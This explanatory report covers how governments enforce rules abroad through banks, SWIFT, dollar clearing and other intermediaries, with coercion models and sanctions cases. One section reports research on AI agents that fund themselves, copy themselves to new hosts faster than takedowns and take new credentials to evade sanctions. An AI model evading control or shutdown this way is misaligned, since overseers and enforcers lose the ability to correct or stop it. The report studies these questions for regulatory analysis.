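# Enforcing rules on actors abroad through the banks, cloud providers and other intermediaries they depend on

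## How a government reaches someone outside its territory

A government that wants to change the conduct of someone abroad usually cannot lawfully arrest that person, seize their property or search their premises. But it may have power over a business the person depends on, such as a bank or cloud provider, and it can order that business to hand over information or stop serving its customer. The United States has used this method heavily, mainly through banks, because firms all over the world trade in dollars and most dollar payments between banks pass through institutions on US soil. The method is now relevant to artificial intelligence too, because software that acts on its own can run far from the people who started it, but someone still has to supply its computing power.

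### Making rules and enforcing them

A state's jurisdiction is its lawful power over people and events. Oxman (2007), in *Jurisdiction of States*, distinguishes the power to make rules, the power to judge breaches of them, and the power to forcibly impose consequences such as loss of liberty or property. The limits on these three powers differ considerably.

States have wide freedom to make rules about conduct abroad. Dodge, Roberts and Stephan, who drafted the jurisdiction sections of an influential American restatement of foreign relations law, write in *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law* (2018) that states need only a "genuine connection" with what they regulate. The connection can be that the conduct took place on the state's territory, was carried out by one of its nationals, caused harm within its borders, or threatened its security. A government can therefore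 forbid its citizens to pay bribes anywhere in the world and make it a crime for a foreigner in another country to defraud its residents.

In the 1927 *Lotus* case, a dispute between France and Turkey over a collision at sea, the Permanent Court of International Justice laid down the principle that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. Ryngaert's *International jurisdiction law* counts arresting a fugitive, seizing evidence and inspecting a facility as exercises of that power, and all of them require the other state's consent. States sometimes break the rule by abducting suspects, but abduction is a poor basis for routine regulation. Israeli agents abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Argentina in 1960, which drew a resolution from the UN Security Council, and the US Supreme Court held in 1992 that a suspect's forcible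 abduction from Mexico did not bar his trial.

A court judgment does not solve the problem either. Dodge and his co-authors find almost no limit in customary international law on a court's power to hear a case against a foreigner, apart from immunities such as those that protect foreign states. But when other states think a court has overreached, they decline to recognise its judgment. A defendant who keeps no property in the court's country and never visits can ignore the result. The court's government can still ask for help from the government where the defendant lives, but that government may see nothing wrong with the conduct or may profit from it.

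### The enforcer, the intermediary and the target

Accounts of regulation usually describe two parties, one that makes the rule and one that must follow it. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott and Levi-Faur, 2017) adds a third, the intermediary, which stands between them and may supply expertise, help put the rule into practice or monitor those it binds. Domestic law has many intermediaries, such as the accountant who must sign off on a US public company's annual report before its release. Across borders, the intermediary's role is narrower and less voluntary. The enforcer, meaning the government or agency that wants a rule obeyed, can punish the intermediary but not the target, so it holds the intermediary responsible for the target's conduct.

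In a hypothetical case, a firm in Chicago sells unlicensed investments to Americans. As regulators close in, it incorporates in another country, moves its staff and computers there, and keeps selling by telephone and internet. The US licensing rule still applies because the harm falls on people in the United States. But US officers cannot enter the new office, and the local government has no interest in helping.

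The firm's customers pay in dollars, so it needs a local bank that can receive dollars. The local bank cannot settle dollar payments alone and routes them through its account at a New York bank, known as a correspondent account. The New York bank is subject to US law, so US authorities can act without sending anyone to the firm's country. They can order the New York bank to disclose the firm's payments or refuse them, and they can warn the local bank that its correspondent account is at risk. If the local bank earns $100,000 a year from the firm and $10 million from business that requires dollars, it will close the firm's account. Any other bank the firm approaches will face a similar trade-off.

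The legality of this pressure depends on how far it extends along the chain of intermediaries. An order to a bank in New York about payments in New York is ordinary territorial enforcement. US courts have gone further and used such payments as grounds for jurisdiction over the foreigners who made them. In *United States v Zarrab* (2016), a criminal sanctions case, the court treated the use of a US correspondent account as an export of services from the United States. Ryngaert considers such a fleeting connection problematic because people involved in a complicated financial system may not foresee that American law will apply to them. He notes, however, that other states have hardly protested such claims in criminal cases.

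The legality of orders to produce records held abroad is less settled. American courts issued such orders to companies and banks decades before the internet, and several Western governments now issue similar ones to internet companies. Ryngaert describes the practice as a form of indirect enforcement outside the state's territory and leaves open whether international law permits it.

### Visibility and denial

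Very few governments could do what the United States did in the Chicago example. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Farrell and Newman, offers a much-cited explanation based on the shape of networks. A messaging system or a marketplace becomes more useful to each user as more people use it, so newcomers join where most others already are, and a few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic. Leaving a hub is then difficult, because a rival has to persuade many users to switch at about the same time.

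SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels through which banks send one another payment instructions, grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. European banks and some American ones built it to make payments efficient, and partly because they feared depending on a rival system that belonged to a single New York bank. In doing so, they also created a hub that governments could use.

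A government with power over a hub can watch what passes through it. This visibility is what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer could see everybody. The government can also shut others out of the hub or penalise them for using it. This denial is what they call the chokepoint effect, though "chokepoint" ordinarily means an intermediary that the target cannot replace at a bearable cost. In the Chicago case, visibility means reading the New York bank's records to learn who sends the firm money and where the money goes next, and denial means blocking the payments. An enforcer may have to choose between them, because the bank's records stop showing the firm's transactions once it loses its account.

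Farrell and Newman set two conditions for using a hub like this. The government must have physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, alone or with allies who agree. It must also have a domestic agency with the legal authority to demand data or order a cut-off, and face no domestic law or political resistance strong enough to stop it. European privacy law, for instance, limits the data that internet companies may collect and store, which makes it harder for European governments to exploit the visibility a hub provides.

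Comparing SWIFT with the internet shows why a government needs both jurisdiction and institutions. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies together had the jurisdiction and the institutions for both visibility and denial. The internet is centralised too, with about 300 cables carrying 97 percent of the traffic between continents, and many of the dominant companies are American. Washington had visibility because, without asking any ally, it could oblige those companies to provide information. But as of 2019 it lacked denial, because it had no institution with the power to make them cut another country off.

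Power over a hub, such as a country's banks, lets a government reach foreign firms that need the hub but sell nothing in that country. This differs from the power of market size, which lets a government with many rich consumers make foreign companies follow its rules as a condition of selling to them, as the European Union does with data protection.

The evidence for this well-known theory is limited. Farrell and Newman describe their two case histories as a "plausibility probe", and two networks in which the United States is central cannot establish how often hubs form or how long they last. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose theory of interdependence Farrell and Newman dispute, expected several hubs to coexist and the imbalances to shrink over time. Farrell and Newman limit their own claim to the short to medium term. They also exclude commodities that need no shared infrastructure and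 have many sellers, so that a buyer who loses one supplier can turn to another.

### What changes when the target moves

A target is mobile to the extent that it can run the same business from somewhere else. A mine cannot move, but a trading company with a small staff, rented computers and online customers can move quickly, and may move again if the new country turns hostile.

When a company moves abroad, the legal effect depends on which ties to its old country it ends. Oxman explains that states claim authority over companies that are incorporated in their territory, have their seat there or, for some purposes, are controlled by people there. A company can change its place of incorporation by filing papers and its seat by moving its management. But its owners keep their nationality when they move, so their home country's rules can still apply. Ryngaert adds a ground he calls anti-evasion,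 which lets a state regulate artificial arrangements set up abroad to escape its law. The old government therefore often keeps its power to make rules for the firm, but it can no longer search the firm's office or arrest its directors, because they are now in the territory of another government, which may have laxer rules.

A firm that moves abroad replaces some of its suppliers but keeps others. A Chicago firm that moves gets a new landlord and a new local bank, and neither is of much use to the US authorities. But its customers have not changed, so it still needs dollars, and those dollars still pass through New York. The intermediaries useful to an enforcer are those that a target needs wherever it goes and cannot easily replace.

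### AI agents, with and without an owner

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks in several steps, with or without a person supervising each one. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the usual design in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*. A large language model, the type of model behind chatbots, plans the next step. A program around the model, called the harness, turns the plan into an action and returns the result to the model, which then plans again. Other software, called the scaffold, gives the model tools and services such as a memory.

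These parts can be in different countries. An operator living in one country can run the harness on a rented server in a second and send each planning step to a model provider in a third. Relocation means moving the agent's hosting, its operator or both to another jurisdiction. Moving the hosting may only require copying files to a server abroad and restarting the program, which makes an agent easier to move than almost any firm.

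It still has bills to pay. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, work out what an agent would need in order to keep itself going without a human sponsor. Its expected revenue over some period must at least cover its operating costs:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

The costs are inference (running the trained model), outside tools, rented computing and storage, transaction fees, and work wasted on failures and retries. Nearly every cost is a payment to a person or company that an enforcer may have power over.

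Qu and colleagues sort AI agents into four levels by how independent they are of their makers. At the first level, a sponsor provides the agent's accounts and computing and can shut it down by withdrawing them. At the second, the agent earns its own money and can keep running after its sponsor loses interest, but it depends on a particular host, which can shut it down however much money it has. At the third, the agent copies itself to new hosts faster than anyone takes the old ones down. At the fourth, it also revises its own methods as conditions change, and no single administrator controls it. Qu and colleagues expect regulation tied to a place or a legal entity to work less well on agents that can switch hosts and countries and pay through networks open to anyone. When they wrote, in April 2026, no agent had reached the fourth level. They classed Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own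 social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, as a partial case.

Whether a person is responsible for an AI agent matters more to an enforcer than how capable the software is. An owner who moves an agent abroad is in much the same position as the Chicago firm, because the owner chose the move, collects the profits and has something to lose. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) considers a hypothetical "Orphan" AI whose maker still receives its earnings. Whether the AI is classed as property or as an agent then makes little difference to who profits, and if it is property, the maker is responsible for harm from its use. The maker loses control once the AI sets up and runs its own business, which the maker may have been unable to foresee or prevent. Under existing rules, however, the AI would need legal persons to manage a corporation.

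An agent can also end up with nobody to answer for it. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine a program that earns enough to pay for its servers and keeps running for years after its owner's death. They also describe owners who hide behind anonymous shell companies or decentralised networks. The two situations look the same from outside, but they leave an enforcer with different options. An enforcer can still deter a hidden owner, and may find a name in payment or hosting records. If the owner is dead, the enforcer can only cut off the agent's supplies and seize its funds. Leibo and colleagues think ownerless agents will inevitably become more common, but they give no figures. Judging by the evidence from Qu and colleagues, hidden owners are probably the larger problem for now.

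No jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous AI agents as of April 2026, according to *AI Identity* (2026). *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register that ties each agent's acts to a legal person, but acknowledges that an unregistered agent would fall outside the scheme, and those dealing with it could not verify its authority. Enforcing registration would therefore depend on hosts, payment companies and other intermediaries refusing to serve unregistered agents.

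Leibo and colleagues draw on an older remedy from maritime law. Shipowners are often distant, foreign or concealed, so courts allow a claimant to sue the ship itself, and officers can arrest it and sell it to pay the judgment. The remedy resembles pressure through a supplier in that it depends on the ship coming within the court's reach, as ships must when they call at a port. It also depends on there being only one ship. Leibo and colleagues point out that an agent under sanction could copy itself and obtain new credentials. A court that had seized one copy could not be sure that another was not already running elsewhere.

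## When an intermediary is hard enough to replace

Pressure through an intermediary works only to the extent that the next-best supplier would leave the target worse off. A firm that loses its bank may find another within weeks, whereas a ship has to call at a port sooner or later. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses this idea to model how much one country can extract from foreign firms by threatening to withhold something they buy, and estimates the amount for the United States and China.

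### The most an enforcer can demand

The model has three stages. First, governments set policies for their own firms, such as a subsidy for a domestic payment system. Then one powerful country, the enforcer, makes foreign firms a take-it-or-leave-it offer: meet its demands or lose the inputs it controls. The enforcer may demand money, a change in what the firm buys and from whom, or a political concession. Finally, the firms buy, produce and sell.

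A firm's inside option is what its business is worth if it accepts and keeps its access. Its outside option is what it has left if it refuses, loses access and makes do with other suppliers. It accepts only if

$$V(\tau) - T \geq V^{o}$$

Here V(τ) is the firm's profit with access when it follows the enforcer's instructions τ about its purchases, T is any payment it hands over, and V° is its profit without access. This condition is the participation constraint. The enforcer's power over the firm is the slack in this constraint before the enforcer demands anything, which is the firm's profit with access minus its profit without. A firm that earns $100 million with access and $70 million without will accept demands that cost it up to $30 million and refuse any that cost more.

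The ceiling limits how much the firm can be made to lose by complying, but the enforcer may gain far more than the firm loses. As Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger explain in *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), the United States pressed European governments and firms to stop using network equipment from China's Huawei. Huawei's technology is worth more to each user when others adopt it too, so every European refusal also made it less attractive in countries that Washington could not press.

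An enforcer can widen the gap between what a target gets by complying and what it gets by refusing. It can combine threats, for instance by withholding both dollar payments and semiconductors for a single act of disobedience, or it can offer rewards. In *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) treat a promise of aid or technology as raising the target's inside option, which is the value of complying, and a threat as lowering its outside option, which is the value of refusing. Either one lets the enforcer demand more.

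### What it costs to lose a supplier

The size of the gap depends mostly on how well other suppliers can substitute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *e*. If one supplier's price rises by 1 percent relative to another's, buyers reduce their purchases from it by about *e* percent relative to their purchases from the other. A high value means the suppliers are nearly interchangeable.

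Suppose that the enforcer's side receives a share *s* of what a firm spends on some imported input, and that *e* is above 1. If the firm loses those suppliers, the cost of the input is multiplied by

$$(1-s)^{-1/(e-1)}$$

The formula comes from a standard trade model in which the cost of a basket of similar goods is

$$P = \left(\sum_k a_k\, p_k^{\,1-e}\right)^{1/(1-e)}$$

where *p* is each supplier's price and *a* reflects how much buyers like its version. Each supplier's term in the sum is proportional to its share of spending. Removing suppliers with a combined share *s* therefore shrinks the sum to 1 − *s* of its former size, and the exponent turns that into a higher cost.

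| Share of supply lost | *e* = 1.78 | *e* = 3 | *e* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 times the cost | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 85% | 11 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 47 | 4.5 | 1.8 |

The middle column uses a round number for illustration. The outer columns use the values Clayton and colleagues adopt, 1.78 for financial services and 6 for all other goods and services.

In the middle column, raising the enforcer's market share from 50 to 85 percent adds 1.2 to the multiplier, while raising it from 85 to 95 percent adds 1.9. The multiplier depends on how much supply the firm can still find elsewhere, which falls from 15 percent of the market to 5 percent in the second step. An enforcer should therefore judge the strength of its position by the part of the market it does not control.

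The multiplier overstates the harm to the whole business, because the input is only one of the firm's costs and the firm may also have domestic suppliers. It may understate the harm at the start, because the model describes the medium run, when firms have had time to rearrange their purchases but not to build a new industry. A bank that loses its dollar account overnight has not had time to do either.

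### How much of world finance the United States and its allies control

To measure power over a whole country, Clayton and colleagues add up the losses across sectors. In slightly simpler notation than theirs, the formula is

$$\text{Power} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\sum_{G}\Omega_G\,\frac{1}{1-h_G}\,\log\!\left(1-m_G+m_G\,(1-s_G)^{\frac{h_G-1}{e_G-1}}\right)$$

The sum runs over two sectors *G*, finance and everything else. The other symbols mean the following:

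- Ω is the share of producers' spending that goes to the sector.
- *m* is the share of that spending that goes abroad.
- *s* is the share of those imports that comes from the enforcer, or from the enforcer and its allies together.
- *e* is the elasticity of substitution among foreign suppliers, as above.
- *h* is the elasticity between imports as a group and the domestic version. Clayton and colleagues set it at half of *e*, on the view that a domestic product replaces a foreign one less well than another foreign one does.
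- β describes returns to scale. At their value of 0.8, output grows more slowly than inputs, and the fraction at the front equals 4.

The result is the logarithm of producers' profits with access minus the logarithm of their profits without it. For small values this is close to the percentage of profits they would lose. When *h* is close to 1, each sector contributes about

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,\Omega_G\, m_G\,\frac{-\log(1-s_G)}{e_G-1}$$

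so power is greatest where a country spends heavily on an input, imports much of it, gets nearly all of those imports from the enforcer's side and has poor alternatives.

Clayton and colleagues apply the formula to trade data for 2019. Their US-aligned group consists of the United States, the euro area, Britain, Japan, Canada, Switzerland, South Korea, Taiwan and several smaller countries. The average country got 78 percent of its imported financial services from this group, and many got more than 80 or 90 percent. Producers in the average country spent about 5 percent of their budget on finance, and 17 percent of that went to imports. Putting these averages into the formula gives the last two columns below, in hundredths of a log unit, which are roughly percentages of profits.

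| Who withholds | Share of imported finance | Share of other imports | Loss from finance | Loss from everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and allies | 78% | 54% | 7.2 | 11.0 |
| United States alone | 22% | 9% | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| China | 5% | 12% | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Finance makes up a twentieth of producers' spending but accounts for about two fifths of the US-aligned group's power. China's power comes almost entirely from goods. The formula counts only profits, so the losses are about a fifth as large when measured as a share of national income.

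Individual countries differ widely from the averages. Clayton and colleagues estimate that the United Arab Emirates would lose about 37 points if the whole group withheld its supplies, 27 of them from finance. India would lose about 5 and China about 4, since large economies make more of what they need at home.

The gap between the table's first two rows suggests that American financial power depends heavily on allies. With an elasticity of 1.78, losing American suppliers alone would raise the cost of imported finance by a factor of about 1.4, and losing the whole group would raise it by about 7. The first figure probably understates what the United States can do alone, because the trade data combine payments with insurance and asset management, and Clayton and colleagues suspect that concentration is higher in essential services such as international payments.

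The size of these losses is much less certain than the pattern. Estimates of the elasticity for finance vary, and a value of 3 instead of 1.78 would cut finance's contribution to the group's total from 7.2 points to about 2. Many countries also report their trade in services irregularly, so statisticians fill the gaps with estimates.

### The intermediary's own choice

When an enforcer works through an intermediary, the intermediary must also be willing to give up a paying customer. Clayton and colleagues say that foreign banks comply with American secondary sanctions, which can penalise dealings that have no connection to the United States, because their own American business is valuable to them.

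The local bank in the Chicago example weighed its profit from one customer against its dollar business, but the chance of a cut-off matters too. Let π be a bank's yearly profit from the target, *A* the yearly value of its access to whatever the enforcer controls, and *p* the chance that the enforcer cuts it off for keeping the target. The bank does best to drop the target when

$$\pi < p\,A$$

If a customer brings the bank $5 million and access is worth $500 million, any chance of losing access above 1 percent is enough to make the bank drop the customer. The enforcer therefore does not need to catch most offenders or even threaten to.

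*Geoeconomics* (Maggiori 2026), a set of lecture slides, gives an industrial example. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print circuits on advanced chips, and it relies on American suppliers. The US government wanted ASML to stop certain sales to China and could threaten to extend American export controls to its products. ASML was the intermediary and its Chinese customers were the target.

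The same comparison explains why intermediaries turn away lawful customers. Suppose a small import business earns the bank $20,000 a year. If access is worth $500 million to the bank, the bank does best to close the account when it sees more than a 1 in 25,000 chance that keeping it will get the bank cut off. Investigating the business properly might cost more than the account brings in. An enforcer that raises the penalty to catch more targets therefore also makes banks drop more lawful customers, whose losses appear in neither the banks' accounts nor the enforcer's.

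An intermediary usually loses less by handing over information about a customer than by dropping the customer. A bank that hands over records keeps the account and its profit, unless the customer leaves because of the reporting. A weaker threat is therefore enough to make the bank comply, and a government that could not make foreign banks abandon a whole class of customers may still be able to make them report on those customers.

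Lawyers have studied this kind of pressure for decades, mostly within a single country. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) uses "gatekeeper liability" to mean liability imposed on private parties, such as accountants and lawyers, who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. Kraakman treats it as a supplement to direct deterrence and notes that it raises the same questions of practicality and cost as any other enforcement method.

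Direct deterrence is weak or absent across borders, so enforcement depends more on the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper's refusal must disrupt the misconduct, and it will not if the target can switch to a bank with no American business to lose. Such a bank has a small *A*, and the target may be willing to pay it a high fee because the alternative is having no bank. The gatekeeper must also be able to identify the misconduct at a reasonable cost. A bank can check a name against a list, but it may have no good way to tell whether an unfamiliar trading company is acting for someone on that list.

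### Threats too costly to carry out

The comparison also depends on *p*, the chance that the enforcer would carry out its threat. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* avoids this uncertainty by assuming that every foreign firm is tiny. The enforcer can then exclude a firm that refuses without changing anything else in the economy, so it loses nothing by punishing the firm, and everyone expects it to do so.

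Cutting off a bank that handles a large part of a country's foreign payments would stop its innocent customers from paying American exporters and might frighten its lenders. Frieden (2026) writes in *Comment* that sanctions are credible only if the government imposing them can withstand pressure from those at home who bear the costs. Their losses may be large, since an input that matters greatly to foreign buyers may also be especially profitable for the firms that sell it.

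If the bank in the earlier example thinks the chance of a cut-off is 0.5 percent, its expected loss is $2.5 million, less than the $5 million it makes from the target, so it keeps the account. Threats of exclusion can therefore fail against the largest intermediaries, even though the target would find them hardest to replace. But large intermediaries also have more to lose. A bank with $20 billion at stake would give up $5 million if it thought the chance of a cut-off was more than 1 in 4,000.

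An enforcer can partly avoid the problem by threatening a penalty it is willing to impose. A $200 million fine does no comparable damage to the bank's other customers, and the bank will drop the target if the chance of paying the fine exceeds 2.5 percent. The fine still depends on access, because a foreign bank with no assets in the enforcer's country could refuse to pay unless losing its account there would cost it more.

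### Why heavy use produces substitutes

The firms in the model respond to threats after they are made, but their governments can prepare for them. Clayton and colleagues study this in a simplified world where every country's banks can use either a domestic payment service or a global one run by the enforcer. Each service works better as more banks use it. Only a country's own banks can use its domestic service, so the global one is more efficient if all banks join.

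The enforcer wants foreign banks to use its service more than is efficient. Each bank that switches leaves the domestic service with fewer users, which makes it a worse alternative for any bank that later refuses a demand. The enforcer then sets its demands so high that the banks are no better off complying than refusing.

A government that foresees this gains nothing by letting its banks join the global service. In the simplified model, its best policy is to bar its banks from the service and subsidise the domestic alternative. When every government does this, the enforcer loses all its power. The other countries end up worse off than if nobody had used the global service for coercion, because each now relies on a smaller and less efficient system. Each departure also encourages others by making the global service less useful to the remaining members.

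Clayton and colleagues call this complete break-up an extreme outcome of their assumptions, and in the fuller version of the model governments only move toward it. Their explanation of why governments act when banks do not applies more widely. A single European bank that gives in to an American demand considers its own profits but ignores how its choice affects the number of users a European alternative will have.

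Even a small alternative can matter. With an elasticity of 3, a rival supplier that grows from 1 to 10 percent of the market reduces the cost multiplier from 10 to about 3.2, while further growth to 20 percent reduces it only to 2.2. The rival gains little of that lost power, because withdrawing its own 10 percent would raise the buyer's costs by just 5 percent. Maggiori therefore argues that a 10 percent Chinese share of financial services would have little economic effect but vast consequences for American power, and that this is overlooked in Washington debates. Russia's attempt to reduce its dependence after 2014 seems to fit this pattern, though Clayton and colleagues call the data inconclusive.

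A government targeted in this way benefits most from diversifying where control is most concentrated. At the average shares above, and with *h* equal to 1 in the formula, moving a dollar of spending away from US-aligned finance reduces the group's power about 13 times as much as moving a dollar away from its other exports. A country can therefore become a good deal safer without giving up most of its trade.

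In the model, the enforcer can remedy this by committing in advance to take only a fixed fraction of each firm's inside option. Suppose a country's firms earn $100 million with the global service and $70 million without it. If the enforcer can take the whole $30 million difference, the country's government keeps its firms off the service and the enforcer gets nothing. If the enforcer can bind itself to take only $10 million, the firms keep $90 million and joining is worthwhile. Clayton and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small fraction leaves both sides better off than no commitment.

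Such a promise is hard to make believable, because once other countries have given up their alternatives, the enforcer is tempted to take more. Clayton and colleagues suggest that bodies such as the World Trade Organization can serve as such commitments, even when their rules constrain only the dominant country. They also think that China under Xi and the United States under Trump are less committed to the old rules, which may help explain why so many governments are now reviewing their dependence on both.

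There is some evidence that firms behave as the model predicts. The research group has used language models to search company earnings calls and analysts' reports for signs of economic pressure. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) reports that Western firms mostly described complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China, while Chinese firms responded to semiconductor controls by doing more research at home. Companies have reasons to tell investors that they obey the law, so this evidence of compliance is weaker than sales records would be.

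### What the model leaves out

Frieden welcomes the approach but doubts that anyone can know what a government is trying to achieve. Using the model requires knowing how much a government values political aims relative to economic ones, and we cannot infer this from its behaviour because governments also act strategically. We can therefore use the participation constraint to work out the most an enforcer could obtain, but not what the enforcer will ask for or how much it will sacrifice to get it.

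He also objects to treating a country as a single decision-maker. If a target government's army is blocking a concession, cutting the country's general aid may change nothing, because the army does not feel the loss. Making military aid depend on the concession could work, since the army would lose that aid by continuing to block it. The objection is weaker when the target is a company, which usually has fewer factions and a clearer idea of how losing a supplier would affect it.

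A more important gap for enforcement through intermediaries is that Clayton and colleagues' model assumes full information, so everyone in it knows who everyone else is. In practice, a bank may not know who controls a customer, and an enforcer may not know which banks serve its target. Concealment can therefore defeat a threat that would be large enough under full information. The estimates of power also measure what producers would lose if a supplier withdrew, not whether threats have changed their conduct. Clayton and colleagues say the field still needs credible causal evidence on that point.

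### Four tests

The model and the gaps in it suggest four questions to ask about any proposed chokepoint:

1. Can the target substitute? The answer depends on how much of the supply lies outside the enforcer's reach and how well it would serve the target, including anything the target could provide for itself.
2. Can the enforcer reach the intermediary? It needs legal power over the business, or control over something that the business values more than the target's custom.
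3. Can the intermediary recognise the target? If checking costs more than a customer is worth, the intermediary will either miss targets or turn away lawful customers along with them.
4. Is the threat credible? The intermediary must believe that the enforcer would accept the damage to its own side from carrying it out.

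## Dollar clearing and correspondent accounts

Dollar clearing, the settlement of dollar payments between banks, is the United States' best-known source of power over people abroad. That power extends even to foreign companies that do no business in America, as long as they pay each other in dollars.

### How a dollar payment travels

Suppose that a tyre importer in Kenya owes $400,000 to a manufacturer in Indonesia. The dollars in the importer's account are only a promise by its bank in Nairobi. The bank keeps dollars of its own in a correspondent account in New York, and the manufacturer's bank in Jakarta has an account at a different New York bank. The payment takes five steps:

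1. The importer tells the Nairobi bank to pay. The bank subtracts $400,000 from the importer's balance and sends an instruction over SWIFT to its New York correspondent.
2. The correspondent checks the names in the message against sanctions lists. If it finds no match, it subtracts $400,000 from the Nairobi bank's account.
3. It pays the Jakarta bank's correspondent through Fedwire or CHIPS, the two main American systems for large payments.
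4. The second correspondent makes its own checks, adds $400,000 to the Jakarta bank's account and confirms this over SWIFT.
5. The Jakarta bank adds the money to the manufacturer's balance.

SWIFT messages carry instructions to debit or credit accounts, not the money itself, as the CPMI (a committee of central banks that sets payment standards) explains. The money moves between accounts in the United States, in steps 2 to 4, and never reaches Nairobi or Jakarta. If both foreign banks use the same New York correspondent, it debits one account and credits the other, and step 3 is not needed. If the Nairobi bank is too small to have an account in New York, it pays through a larger bank that has one, which makes the chain longer.

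The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, owns Fedwire and uses it to transfer each payment in full between the accounts that banks hold with it. CHIPS belongs to The Clearing House, a company owned by large banks, and offsets payments against one another so that its members need much less cash to settle them. The Clearing House's *CHIPS Network Volume and Value Statistics* (2026) gives an average of $2.01 trillion a day for 2025, in about 632,000 payments, and $2.21 trillion a day for the first months of 2026. On its busiest day on record, 28 November 2025, CHIPS processed $2.97 trillion, which The Clearing House (2025) reported broke a record from the 2008 financial crisis. Fedwire handles more than $4.7 trillion a day, according to a July 2025 announcement by Federal Reserve Financial Services. Both totals include payments between Americans, so neither measures how much foreign business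 passes through New York.

In 2025, 42 institutions took part in CHIPS, down from 52 in 2011, while the average daily value per participant rose from $31 billion to $48 billion. Many more banks can use Fedwire, but a fairly small number of large banks handle most correspondent business for foreign banks. US authorities can therefore watch or stop many foreign payments by supervising a few dozen institutions.

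### Losing SWIFT and losing the dollar account

A bank that loses access to SWIFT keeps its accounts and can still send instructions by telex, email or another network. But these methods are slow and prone to error, and many correspondents will not accept them, which disrupts the bank's payments in every currency. If a bank instead loses its New York account, it can still exchange messages with the rest of the world and pay in euros or yen, but it cannot pay in dollars unless another bank lets it use an account.

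Iranian banks lost access to dollars before they lost access to SWIFT. American rules had allowed US banks to handle Iran-related dollar payments that began and ended at banks that were neither American nor Iranian, but the Treasury withdrew this exemption in November 2008. SWIFT kept its Iranian members until March 2012, when the European Union ordered it to disconnect about 30 of them. Most returned in 2016 after the agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, but the Treasury did not restore the dollar exemption, so for more than two years they could send messages to New York but could not settle dollar payments there. SWIFT suspended many of them again in November 2018, under American pressure and without a European order.

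Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, lost its correspondent accounts in the United States before it lost access to SWIFT. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States gave American banks until late March to close those accounts. The European Union removed seven other Russian banks from SWIFT that March but did not remove Sberbank until June. It left Gazprombank connected because European buyers needed a way to pay for Russian gas.

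The US government can close a foreign bank's correspondent account in New York on its own, but excluding a bank from the SWIFT messaging network normally requires European consent, because SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative under European law. Access to dollars is also harder to replace than access to SWIFT. A bank can send payment messages another way, but a dollar balance is worth little unless other banks will accept it in payment.

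### Liability for a payment that touches New York

Primary sanctions are prohibitions that apply to US persons and to transactions with a US connection. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers them and keeps a list of people and companies that Americans may not deal with. If the Indonesian manufacturer were on that list, the New York correspondent would have to block the payment, which means freezing the $400,000 rather than sending it back. The importer would lose the use of its money and still owe the debt, and the correspondent would need OFAC's permission to release the funds.

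The New York bank faces strict civil liability, so OFAC can fine it for handling a prohibited payment even if it had no reason to know that the payment was prohibited (U.S. Departments of Commerce, the Treasury and Justice, *Tri-Seal Compliance Note*, 2024).

Primary sanctions mostly do not bind a bank in Nairobi, because it is not American. But US law also forbids foreigners to cause a US person to violate sanctions, whether or not that person realises it. If the Nairobi bank routes a prohibited payment through New York, it causes its US correspondent bank to provide a financial service to a sanctioned party, and so breaks US law even though it acted only in Kenya.

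OFAC applies this rule to quite small cases. A customer of Swedbank Latvia, part of a Swedish banking group, used online banking from an internet address in Crimea to send payments through US correspondents to people there. The bank agreed in 2023 to pay $3.4 million over 386 apparent violations of the sanctions on Crimea. Toll, an Australian freight company, agreed in 2022 to pay $6.1 million over payments it had sent or received through US banks for shipments involving North Korea, Iran and Syria. OFAC did not need to show that either company meant to break the law. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges for wilful violations, which carry up to 20 years in prison.

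The rule places responsibility on the party most likely to know what a payment is for. The Nairobi bank knows its customer and can ask for the invoice, while a New York correspondent does not know the importer or the manufacturer and can check only what is in the payment message. The Nairobi bank avoids this liability if it keeps the payment entirely out of the United States, though it may then face secondary sanctions.

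### BNP Paribas

Banks in the United States use software to screen incoming payment messages for sanctioned countries, names on sanctions lists and other revealing words or numbers. BNP Paribas, the largest bank in France, kept such details out of its messages for years. It admitted in the plea documents for the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. BNP Paribas S.A* (2014) that it had omitted or removed the names of Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients, told other banks to leave them out, and sent payments through unrelated banks to disguise where they came from.

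BNP Paribas used cover payments to hide its clients from American sanctions filters, though such payments also had ordinary commercial uses. A cover payment split the payment instruction into two messages. One went directly from the payer's bank to the payee's bank and named their customers. The other instructed the New York banks to move the money, and at the time it had to name only the banks involved.

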